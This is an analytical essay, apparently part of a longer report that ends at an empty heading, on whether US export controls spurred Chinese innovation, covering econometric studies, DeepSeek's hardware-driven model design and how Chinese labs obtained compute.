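In June 2007 BIS, the US export-control agency, restricted exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Its July 2006 draft rule had listed 77 categories, but after public comments BIS removed 18 and controlled the other 59. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported goods in any of the 59 categories before 2007 with firms that had imported goods in some of the 18 but none of the 59.

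This is a better comparison than most studies of export controls can make, because BIS had considered restricting both sets of goods. It still isn't a random experiment, because BIS decided what to remove based on military usefulness, the size of US exports and whether China could buy the same thing elsewhere.

The rule caused a shortage. Relative to the comparison firms, importers of controlled goods bought 89.5% less of them from the United States and 55.4% less from the world as a whole, so other countries did not fill the gap. The importers also did more research. Their R&D spending rose by 49.1%, their patent applications by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1%, and those on other subjects by 41.6%. The study estimates each figure separately, so the overall rise in patent applications can be smaller than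 both. The increase in research continued for years and came mainly from private firms.

This case comes closest to supporting the lab-rate claim, because the firms did more research overall as well as moving towards the controlled technologies. But the result depends somewhat on the method. When Liu and colleagues matched each importer with a similar firm, patenting still rose significantly but R&D spending did not. Another method, which used far fewer firms because it required complete records for every year, gave estimates of similar size, but the rise in total patents was no longer significant.

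The extra research had not made up for the missing goods by 2013, when the data end. Sales at the affected firms were 3.4% lower than they would otherwise have been, and capital was 5.7% lower. The study does not show whether the patents eventually raised productivity.

In the study, patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361% among Chinese companies that supplied these importers and worked in the industries that make those goods. Their other patenting did not change significantly. The percentage is large partly because these companies had hardly patented in these fields before. The increase was about 0.07 applications per firm per year, which implies a starting level of about 0.02, or one application a year for every 50 firms.

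The 361% figure may also overstate what happened to a typical supplier. The tax records that identify suppliers begin in 2014, so Liu and colleagues treated that year's suppliers as the suppliers for the whole period from 2000 to 2013. Some of these firms may have won their customers after 2007 because they had learned to make the controlled goods.

The rule also removed these suppliers' American competitors. Importers had to cope without a part, but a Chinese company that could make it gained customers who could no longer buy it from an American firm. Liu and colleagues cite research by Réka Juhász on Napoleonic France, where a blockade encouraged firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning. French spinners likewise gained from the absence of British competition.

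### Chinese firms on the Entity List

The 2007 rule controlled particular goods, whereas the Entity List, which BIS also administers, names organisations. US companies need a licence to sell these organisations certain goods, software and technology. The number of Chinese firms on the list rose from 3 in 1997 to 345 in 2022.

Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling?*, identified 182 of these firms in a worldwide patent database. They compared firms that joined the list from 2013 onwards with unlisted firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. The listed firms filed 9.9% fewer patents than expected. The shortfall was 14.0% after adjusting for patent quality, measured by how often later patents cite each one.

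The fall came entirely from firms that had worked with US inventors before being listed, and these firms reduced their US collaborations afterwards. Listed firms with no earlier US collaborators filed more patents than expected, both in total and in high technology. This seems to be mainly because more of them filed any patents at all in a given year, since those already filing did not file significantly more.

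Cao and colleagues conclude that the listed firms suffered mainly because they lost American collaborators. Among Chinese firms outside the list, patenting correlated more strongly with US collaboration than with collaboration with Europe or the richer Asian economies. But this difference may partly reflect a general dependence on the United States, because firms with US collaborators probably relied more on American technology in other ways too. Listed firms that already had the largest stocks of good patents in their industries lost less, which fits either explanation.

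Patenting also fell slightly at unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields of technology and at firms in fields that build on the affected ones. It rose in the fields that the affected technologies draw on. Patenting by American firms in the affected fields did not change significantly overall, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents. The list therefore seems to have reduced invention at the firms it targeted without measurably increasing American invention.

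Other studies of the Entity List disagree about its effects. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that listing raised manufacturers' R&D intensity by 16.58% in the following year but did little or nothing to increase their research output, and may have reduced it. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in either R&D spending or R&D intensity. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, which covers companies traded on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022, found that both R&D and patent applications rose after listing. The rise was concentrated in firms with high input costs and strong competitors.

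### Why the studies disagree

Under the 2007 rule, importers lost access to specific goods but could still work with American researchers and buy most other American products. A firm on the Entity List could lose much more, including software, technical help and research partners. Patenting also rose at Entity List firms that had no American collaborators to lose, so the two studies are more comparable than this difference suggests.

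Higher R&D spending can also produce fewer inventions than before. A firm that can no longer buy a component may pay engineers to copy it, and their salaries count as R&D even if they only reproduce something already on the market. Chen's *US sanctions boost China's R&D investment and output in some hi-tech fields* reports on a Chinese study of nearly 1,000 companies in which sanctions raised R&D investment by 52.9%. The cost of innovation also rose significantly, so the same amount of money bought less than before.

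R&D intensity is even harder to interpret, since economists usually define it as R&D spending divided by sales. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that being added to the Entity List cut firms' revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%. If a firm's revenue falls by 58% and its research spending stays the same, its R&D intensity becomes 2.4 times as high without any additional research. The two studies use different samples, so the 58% can't be used to correct the 16.58%.

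The patent studies also count different things. Liu and colleagues count invention patents and utility models, which protect smaller improvements, while Cao and colleagues count only invention patents and weight them by citations. This doesn't explain the whole difference in their results, because Liu and colleagues also found an increase when they counted only invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted. Counts of patents filed abroad may also understate how much firms invent, because a firm that expects to lose its foreign customers has less reason to pay for patents in their countries.

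Some of the disagreement may come from timing. The 2007 study follows firms for six years after the rule, and the effects grew over that period. Many Entity List additions date from 2018 or later, so researchers had only a few years of data. Yu, Wang and Zhang's *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* found that export controls reduced innovation in the short run, partly because firms had to use worse imported products and had less money left for research. In the long run, the controls pushed firms to do more of their own research.

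Some of the extra research in China may also be due to government subsidies rather than the shortage itself. Hu and colleagues attribute part of the rise in R&D to subsidies and found a larger effect in state-owned firms. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* likewise found that state-owned firms led the increase in innovation among listed firms' Chinese competitors and suppliers. This objection applies less to the 2007 study because its effect came mainly from private firms, although they may have received subsidies too.

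### Replacing an input, saving it or copying a design

A firm that loses an input can look for a replacement or for a way to use less of it. In AI, the replacement might be a Chinese-made chip, and the way to use less might be a training method that needs fewer operations. Both count as innovation in patent data, but only the training method is algorithmic progress.

Much of the evidence above is about replacing a scarce input. The cotton inventors adapted machines to a different kind of cotton, and the Chinese suppliers worked on the goods that American companies could no longer freely sell. Popp's energy patents include both replacements, such as fuel cells and solar power, and ways to use less energy, such as heat pumps and the recovery of waste heat. These cases show that inventors respond to shortages, but they are weaker evidence that a shortage of chips leads to better algorithms,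 which reduce the compute needed rather than replace it.

An industry also needs a substitute for the input it lost. British mills had Indian cotton, which was worse than American cotton but available in large amounts. Without it, no improvement to a gin would have kept the mills running. The mills had little to gain from machines that saved any kind of raw cotton, because less than 10% of American cotton was already going to waste. Even a perfect machine could have produced at most about 11% more yarn from each pound.

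The cotton inventors could also test their ideas easily, because they needed only a little cotton to try out a gin and could often improve a carding machine by altering one part. The blockade therefore made a good idea more valuable without making it much harder to test. By contrast, the Entity List firms that had relied on American collaborators lost people who helped them invent. They lost an input to research as well as to production, as an AI lab does when it loses chips. Their patenting fell, even though they had at least as much reason to innovate as the other listed firms.

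A large market also helps, as it did with Indian cotton. In 2010, China restricted exports of rare earth elements. Manufacturers throughout the rest of the world needed these metals, so anyone who found a solution to the shortage could sell it to many others. Albertson and colleagues describe a study by Laura Alfaro and co-authors which found that the restrictions led to a surge of innovation outside China in the industries that use rare earths most.

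A country can also respond to scarcity by copying. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced electronics to the Soviet bloc through a joint committee called CoCom. Soviet engineers designed some capable computers, including the BESM-6 in the 1960s. But at the end of that decade, the Soviet government decided to base its next family of large computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Sergei Lebedev, whose institute had designed the BESM-6, opposed the decision.

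The Soviet Union copied IBM's computers mainly for the software, because a compatible machine could run the many programs already written for them. The country was short of software as well as good hardware, so copying also saved the work of Soviet programmers, another scarce input. Export controls were only one cause. Soviet factories also struggled to make reliable components, and the country's existing computers were largely incompatible with one another.

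Soviet programmers with slow machines and little memory had good reason to write efficient code. That alone doesn't show that scarcity made them more inventive, because Western programmers of the 1950s and 1960s also worked with very little memory. Copying IBM's System/360 also took time. The first Soviet copies appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the System/360's successor.

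## Which of DeepSeek's methods came from limits on its chips?

DeepSeek-V3 is a good test of whether the chip controls changed what a lab invented, because DeepSeek's engineers have explained in print why they made many of their design choices. Patent counts can't show those reasons. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the model and how the company trained it. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), who work at DeepSeek, explain how the hardware influenced the design. They published the paper in May 2025, months after the public dispute about export controls had begun, so they were writing with hindsight.

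### What the H800 lacked

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, with eight chips in each server. The H800 has the same basic design as the H100 and about the same speed at the arithmetic that AI training needs. To comply with the October 2022 controls, Nvidia reduced the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but not for training language models. It also slowed NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800. Nvidia made a smaller cut to the older A100's NVLink speed, from 600 gigabytes per second to 400.

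These links matter because V3 is too large for one chip. Its 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, would fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each, while the eight chips in a server have 640 gigabytes of memory in total. The chips therefore have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and a chip sits idle when its data arrive late.

Traffic between servers travels over a separate network, InfiniBand, which carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction for each chip, compared with 200 for the H800's NVLink. Nvidia's cuts did not affect InfiniBand, and DeepSeek put eight fast network cards in each server to make up for the weaker NVLink.

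DeepSeek was also limited in how many chips it could connect. It designed a network for up to 16,384 of them, but Zhao and colleagues report that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. They probably mean the US export controls, though the phrase isn't explicit. A small cluster gives engineers reasons to work on different problems than slow links do.

### Multi-head latent attention

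A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce a new token, it combines information from all the earlier ones through a mechanism called attention. Attention has many parallel "heads", and each head needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant the token is, and a value, which contains the information to pass on. Servers store these lists in memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recalculating them for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text.

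Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's keys and values for all the heads into one short list of numbers per layer. The server stores only that list and a small extra key that records the token's position, then uses learned matrices to recover what each head needs. V3 stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes per token. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model that Meta released in 2024, needs 516 kilobytes per token. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache takes up about 7 gigabytes and Llama's about 52. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the method reduces cache size by up to 93.3%.

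A smaller cache would be useful on any chip. The H800 has slower links than the standard H100 but just as much memory, so its limits gave DeepSeek no special reason to shrink the cache. Zhao and colleagues justify the method by noting that the memory language models need grows by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50%, which is a problem for every lab.

The method also continues research that began outside DeepSeek. In 2019, Noam Shazeer of Google proposed multi-query attention, in which all heads share one set of keys and values. Grouped-query attention followed in 2023. It gives each group of heads its own set, and Llama 3.1 uses it. DeepSeek introduced the latent version in its V2 model in 2024. A smaller cache helps a lab with few chips for serving users, but it also helps a lab with many chips that wants to lower its prices.

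### Mixture of experts and the four-server limit

An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into separate blocks called experts, and a small routing layer sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 256 of these experts in each layer that uses the method. It sends each token to eight of them, plus one shared expert that processes every token, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token.

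V3 takes much less arithmetic to train. It needs about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter dense model and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B.

Shazeer and colleagues published a mixture-of-experts layer for neural networks in 2017. GShard, which the V3 report cites as a traditional design of this kind, followed in 2021. DeepSeek's 2024 version divides the network into more experts, each smaller, and makes some of them shared.

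Mixture of experts saves arithmetic but adds communication between chips, because a token's experts are on different chips. In V3, communication took about as long as calculation. On their own, the H800's slow links were a good reason to avoid this design.

The small number of chips explains the choice better. Training V3 would take about 57 days on 2,048 chips. Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, which would have meant 627 days on the same number of chips. DeepSeek could hardly have trained a dense model of that size on its cluster. Meta did have a choice, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that it preferred a dense model because it would be more stable to train.

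DeepSeek then limited each token to at most four of the eight servers that held the experts. Without the limit, a token whose eight experts were all on different servers would have to be sent over the network eight times. The network carries one copy of the token to each server it needs, and NVLink passes it on to other chips inside. If routing were random, a token would need about 5.3 servers on average without the limit, so the limit cuts typical traffic by about a quarter and the worst case by half.

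The four-server limit addresses slow networks between servers, which labs with H100s also have to deal with. Zhao and colleagues present it as a design for the H800, whose NVLink is about four times as fast as the network between servers. But with the same network cards, the H100's NVLink would be nine times as fast as the network, so sending a token once and copying it inside the server would make even more sense. DeepSeek-V2 had already used a similar limit on the number of devices.

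### Training with 8-bit numbers

Most labs trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's heavy calculations, which in theory doubles their speed. Storing activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer, in 8 bits halves the memory they take up. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts in 8 bits, which halves the data sent, but kept 16 bits for the results that come back.

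8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so developers usually multiply a whole array of values by one scaling factor that makes the largest value just fit. A single extreme value then pushes the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek instead used a separate factor for each group of 128 activations and each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

The H800's fast matrix units also keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up a long series of 8-bit products. In DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 terms, this produced errors of up to nearly 2%. The engineers fixed the problem by moving the partial sum to more precise units on the same chip after every 128 terms.

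In this case, a chip's limit did prompt a new method, but export controls didn't create that limit. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a weakness of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The next generation, Blackwell, directly supports scaling in small groups.

Nvidia's software had supported 8-bit training for some time, and the V3 report cites earlier work on low-precision training, including papers from 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek's contribution was to make 8-bit training work at a much larger scale. According to Zhao and colleagues, no open large model had used it before V3.

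To check the method, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both formats, each on about a trillion tokens. The loss, the error measure that training minimises, stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. The larger model had about 230 billion parameters. Based on DeepSeek's figures for operations per token, each of its runs would have used about 4% as many operations as V3's main training run, so comparing the two formats would have taken about 8%. DeepSeek therefore used a sizeable amount of compute on experiments to make training more efficient.

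### Working around slow communication

The H800's slower NVLink most clearly affected how DeepSeek divided work among its chips. Many labs use tensor parallelism, which splits each large matrix multiplication among several chips. The chips must then combine their results in every layer, so the technique needs very fast links. DeepSeek avoided it during training because of the limited NVLink speed, according to Zhao and colleagues.

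To avoid tensor parallelism, DeepSeek had to fit more of the model on each chip. It made room by recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, and by moving a running average of the parameters to the server's ordinary memory. Recalculation is an older technique, and here it let DeepSeek do a little more arithmetic and send less data between chips. Induced innovation theory predicts this substitution, because the H800 had full arithmetic speed but slow communication between chips.

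DeepSeek overlapped much of the remaining communication with calculation, so the chips sent one batch's data while processing another's. If a step needs 10 milliseconds of calculation and 10 of communication, this overlap may cut the total from 20 milliseconds to about 10.

DeepSeek's schedule for this, DualPipe, combines the forward pass of training, which computes the model's predictions, with the backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter. It splits both passes into small pieces and arranges them so that the chip calculates for one pass while it communicates for the other. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's processing units for communication and wrote custom low-level instructions to run them.

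DualPipe built on earlier schedules for training a model in stages across many chips, including 1F1B from 2018, Chimera from 2021 and ZeroBubble from 2023. DualPipe feeds data into the model from both ends, which requires two copies of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that feeding data from both ends turned out to be unnecessary.

The V3 report attributes DualPipe to the heavy traffic between servers that mixture of experts creates, while Zhao and colleagues list it as one way to deal with the H800's constraints. Both can be right, but that traffic runs over InfiniBand, which Nvidia had not slowed. The V3 report also claims that DualPipe is more efficient than earlier schedules even without heavy communication. A lab with H100s would therefore have had a use for it too.

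DeepSeek also tried LogFMT, a new number format for compressing the data that chips send to each other. It was more accurate than standard 8-bit formats in tests on models with about 7 billion parameters. But the H800 converted numbers to and from the format so slowly that combining conversion with communication could add 50–100% overhead, and DeepSeek left it out of V3. The project still fits the direction claim, which predicts that researchers will spend time on ways to reduce traffic.

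### Sorting the methods

| Method | What it saves | Link to the H800's slower NVLink | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training without tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Direct | Existing memory-saving techniques |
| Four-server routing limit | Traffic between servers | Weak: also useful on the H100 | DeepSeek-V2's device limit, 2024 |
| DualPipe | Time spent waiting for data | Partial: also useful on the H100 | 1F1B, 2018; Chimera, 2021; ZeroBubble, 2023 |
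| 8-bit training | Calculation time, memory and some traffic | Slight | Several papers on 8-bit training, 2022–23 |
| Multi-head latent attention | Memory | None | Multi-query attention, 2019; grouped-query attention, 2023 |
| Fine-grained mixture of experts | Arithmetic | None: it adds traffic | Mixture-of-experts layers, 2017; GShard, 2021 |

Latent attention and mixture of experts save the most memory and arithmetic, but they have the weakest connection to the H800's slower NVLink. DeepSeek had already adopted both in V2. The methods more closely connected to the slower NVLink mostly keep chips busy, which recovers speed that an H800 cluster would otherwise lose.

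A shortage of chips could still have encouraged all six, because each lets a lab do more with the hardware it has. This is harder to prove, since any lab that pays for chips has the same incentive to some degree. The papers show that DeepSeek fitted its software closely to the H800, but not that its researchers would have ignored latent attention or mixture of experts if they had been able to buy H100s.

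### Why V3 needed a tenth of Llama's chip-hours

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100 GPU hours, about 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months earlier. DeepSeek also reported that V3 outperformed other open models, so many readers took the ratio as a measure of DeepSeek's efficiency gains.

Most of the 11-fold difference comes from the choice between a dense model and a mixture of experts. Meta put Llama's training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. V3's main training run used 14.8 trillion tokens at about 250 billion operations each, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ in total. V3 therefore needed about a tenth of the operations, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

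Dividing operations by chip-hours gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour for V3's main run, 13% more than Llama's 1.2 × 10¹⁸. But V3's 8-bit arithmetic can in theory run twice as fast as Llama's 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's work on communication thus seems to have prevented a large loss of speed rather than made the H800 far more productive than the H100. Mixture-of-experts models are also harder to run at full speed, so the 13% difference may understate what DeepSeek's engineers achieved.

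The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, an unusually compute-intensive dense model. V3 uses only 37% fewer operations per token than Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model. Alibaba, also a Chinese company, faced the same export controls but released a dense model, so the controls can't fully explain DeepSeek's choice of a sparse one.

V3's total of 2.788 million chip-hours also excludes earlier research and the experiments that DeepSeek used to choose the model's architecture, algorithms and data. After the main training run, DeepSeek used outputs from a model in its R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. Post-training took only 5,000 of the chip-hours, and the total covers only V3's official training, so it leaves out the computing used to develop the R1 model. Meta's figure for the 405B model is likewise a count of training hours.

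The five months between the releases matter too. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, as Lin and Heim estimate, they would cut it by a factor of about 1.5 in five months.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3's cost fitted the existing downward trend. He compared it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company, Anthropic, had trained 9–12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He thought a model as good as V3 would normally cost about an eighth as much as Sonnet (see section one). On that basis, V3's $5.6 million is below the trend only if Sonnet cost more than about $45 million.

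The conclusion depends on Amodei's assumption that training costs fall fourfold each year. His own team's 2020 estimate, which covered only algorithms, was 1.68-fold. If costs instead halve every eight months, and V3 was a factor of two behind Sonnet, the expected saving over a year would be about 5.7-fold, so V3 would beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $32 million. Amodei gave neither an exact cost for Sonnet nor a precise measure of the gap between the models, so his evidence is too rough to show that V3 was exactly on trend. It does rule out the idea that DeepSeek achieved for $6 million what American companies needed billions to do.

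Amodei also denied that DeepSeek had far fewer resources than its American competitors. Press reports said it had 50,000 Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s worth about $1 billion. He could not confirm the number, but guessed that it was within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had. This was part of his argument that DeepSeek's innovations came from talented engineers rather than mainly from the export controls.

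If the 50,000 figure is right, V3's cluster was only 4% of the company's chips. DeepSeek could have had plenty of compute for experiments while lacking one large cluster of well-connected chips. Zhao and colleagues describe the lack of such a cluster, which a count of chips doesn't measure. Amodei's argument therefore weakens the idea that DeepSeek was short of compute overall more than it weakens the idea that the H800 influenced particular designs.

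The two innovations Amodei singled out in V3 were its handling of the key-value cache and changes that took mixture of experts further than before. Latent attention, which shrinks the cache, was not a response to the slower links between chips. Pushing mixture of experts further did require DeepSeek to deal with communication between chips, so part of what impressed Amodei came from that work.

In a July 2024 interview, however, Liang Wenfeng said that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of that interview, supports the part about money. Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, paid for all of DeepSeek's work, and the company had no plans to raise funds elsewhere. Liang also co-wrote the 2025 paper that attributes the small cluster to regulation.

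Liang's remark suggests that DeepSeek would have bought more or better chips at the market price if it could. If so, the shadow price of a chip was above its market price, which gave the company an extra reason to save compute. That fits the direction claim. But Liang called the bans a problem, and his remark doesn't suggest that they made DeepSeek more inventive overall, so it doesn't support the lab-rate claim.

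The two men disagree less than they first appear to, because DeepSeek could have been strongly affected by the shortage, focused its research on it, and still made progress at the usual rate.

### From slow links to long texts

By the time DeepSeek released V4, its papers had begun to emphasise a different constraint, the amount of computation that attention needs for long texts. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues called this a "formidable challenge" for very long texts, even after latent attention had reduced the memory required. They mentioned sparse attention, which skips most of the comparisons, as a possible solution.

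DeepSeek introduced its own version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention, with V3.2 later that year. A small component, the indexer, scores the earlier tokens for relevance, and the model then runs full attention only on those with the highest scores. The indexer still has to process every earlier token, but it uses much less computation for each one than full attention would.

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention that alternate through the model. One merges every few tokens into one cache entry, then uses sparse attention to select the most relevant entries. The other merges many more tokens into each entry but uses all the entries. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since these are usually the most relevant.

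Suppose the first kind merges every four tokens into one entry. A text of a million tokens then has 250,000 entries. If the model selects the 1,000 most relevant, it runs full attention on 1,000 entries instead of a million tokens.

At that length, the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its operations to produce a token, even though it uses 49 billion parameters per token, compared with V3's 37 billion. These figures are for running the finished model, so they don't mean that V4 took 73% less compute to train.

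*DeepSeek-V4* gives the computing resources needed to process long texts as the reason for this work. Reasoning models produce long chains of text before they answer, and software agents may have to read many documents. Those uses matter even to labs with plenty of chips, so the stated reason would apply equally to a lab that didn't use the H20. Section one suggested that the H20 should encourage methods that save arithmetic. V4's attention does save arithmetic, though it saves memory even more. The prediction therefore fits what DeepSeek did, but this doesn't show that the H20 was the reason.

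DeepSeek still works around slow links in V4. It divides the experts into small groups, called waves, and starts computing each wave as soon as its data arrive, while the next wave's data are on the way. The method builds on earlier systems, including Comet (2025), which overlaps computation and data transfer more coarsely. DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips and measured that it ran general inference workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives without this overlap.

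The engineers also worked out how fast a link must be to avoid causing delays. In V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of link speed supports about 6.1 trillion expert operations per second, so a chip running at 600 trillion operations per second needs about 98 gigabytes per second. That is about half of what the H800's NVLink provides in one direction, but about twice what V3's InfiniBand provided. DeepSeek advised chipmakers to aim for this ratio of computing speed to link speed because faster links bring little further benefit.

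DeepSeek also dropped the limit on how many servers a token's experts can occupy, after redesigning how it divides work between chips. The limit had been one of the best-known examples of fitting V3 to its hardware. Its removal suggests that it was a workaround for that hardware rather than an improvement DeepSeek would have wanted on any hardware.

Other parts of V4 came from research outside DeepSeek. Muon, the procedure that adjusts most of V4's parameters during training, was introduced in 2024, and DeepSeek adopted it because models learn faster and more stably with it. V4 also changes how information passes between layers, using a modified version of a method that other researchers published in 2025. DeepSeek modified the method because training often became unstable when it stacked many layers with the original version. Neither change depends on having a chip with slow links.

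V4 also stores most of its experts in 4-bit numbers. This saves memory now, but existing chips do the relevant calculations no faster than with 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek expects that future hardware could make these calculations a third more efficient, so it was designing partly for chips that did not yet exist.

DeepSeek estimates in its V4 report that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, trails the best models by about three to six months. The estimate compares finished models, so it can't separate the effect of having fewer chips from the effects of different data, staff or methods. Still, more than three years after the first controls, DeepSeek did not claim that its efficient methods had closed the gap.

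## What have Chinese labs done as access to chips tightened?

DeepSeek fitted its software to the chips it had, but Chinese companies have also sought more computing power. They have bought the chips that US rules still allowed, obtained others from smugglers, rented more in data centres abroad and begun to use Chinese-made ones. American companies accuse several Chinese labs of training on the outputs of American models. Many Chinese labs also publish their models, which lets other companies run them for users. These practices all make up for missing chips without a better algorithm, so a lab that can easily adopt them has less reason to look for one.

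### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute.

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
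| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |

Later estimates put the rented share lower. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply to remote access and a further fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the same research, puts the rented amount at about 1 million of 4.6 million H100 equivalents.

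*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI calls this roughly a third of China's compute, but its total for China appears to leave out chips rented abroad. Adding a million of those would lower the share to about 23%, close to the Institute for Progress figure.

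If renting and smuggling supply about 45% of China's compute, Chinese labs would have only 55% as much without them. To make up the difference, they would need a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8 on top of the progress they were already making. At Lin and Heim's long-run rate, the whole industry takes about seven months to achieve a gain of that size.

### Tencent's model on permitted chips

In November 2024, Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, a mixture-of-experts model. According to its documentation, Tencent trained it on H20s, which US rules then allowed. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) took this as evidence that better software could defeat controls on hardware.

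They put the H20's performance at three quarters of the H100's, which is much too high if performance means arithmetic speed. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, with the combined arithmetic speed of only about 224,000 H100s.

Most of the methods that Gupta and colleagues describe Tencent using to train Hunyuan-Large were already in general use. Tencent used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that Google introduced in 2019, and DeepSpeed, a Microsoft library that divides a model's parameters and the values used to update them among many chips. It also used a feature of Nvidia's data-centre hardware that lets chips read each other's memory directly. Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that a lab can train a strong model on H20s, but it does little to show that the shortage led to new algorithms.

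Labs whose chips have little memory often imitate one large batch of data by processing several small batches before each update to the model. Gupta and colleagues report that Tencent did not need this technique with the H20, which has 96 gigabytes of memory, compared with the usual 80 on an H100. Tencent also had other chips. Its researchers reported using A100s for an image model in May 2024 and eight H100s for a video-game model later that year.

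### Rented chips and Chinese chips

Rented chips are especially useful for training because they tend to be newer and to sit in larger clusters. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, estimates that they make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese labs had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese labs can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them. If DePue is right, some of the models that people credit to ingenuity under scarcity were built with the same generation of chips that American labs use.

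Chinese-made chips are a slower solution. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). By late 2026, DeepSeek was reportedly training its next flagship models on them, and Alibaba was training the next generation of Qwen on chips of its own design, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

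Supply is the main problem. The Hudson Institute cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make only 1–2% as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has started making the fast memory these chips need, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Even so, the bank UBS expects Chinese firms to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025.

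### Distillation and open release

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, saves a lab some of the work of producing training data and finding out what good answers look like. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, has denied that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, though both companies have an obvious interest in their own accounts.

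Releasing a model openly lets other companies provide some of the compute needed to serve its users. In July 2025, a few days after launching Kimi K2, Moonshot admitted that the model was very slow. Mint reported at the time that serving users had become a tighter bottleneck for Chinese labs than training. Because Moonshot had published K2's parameters, companies with better access to Nvidia chips could run the model for its users.

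The shortage only partly explains the openness, since Chinese policy encouraged open and collaborative innovation as early as 2015. Still, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* found that Chinese developers responded more to US policy than American ones did. It counted forks, the copies that developers make of software projects to modify them. Around major US policy events, weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and 0.012 among American ones.

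### How alternatives weaken the incentive

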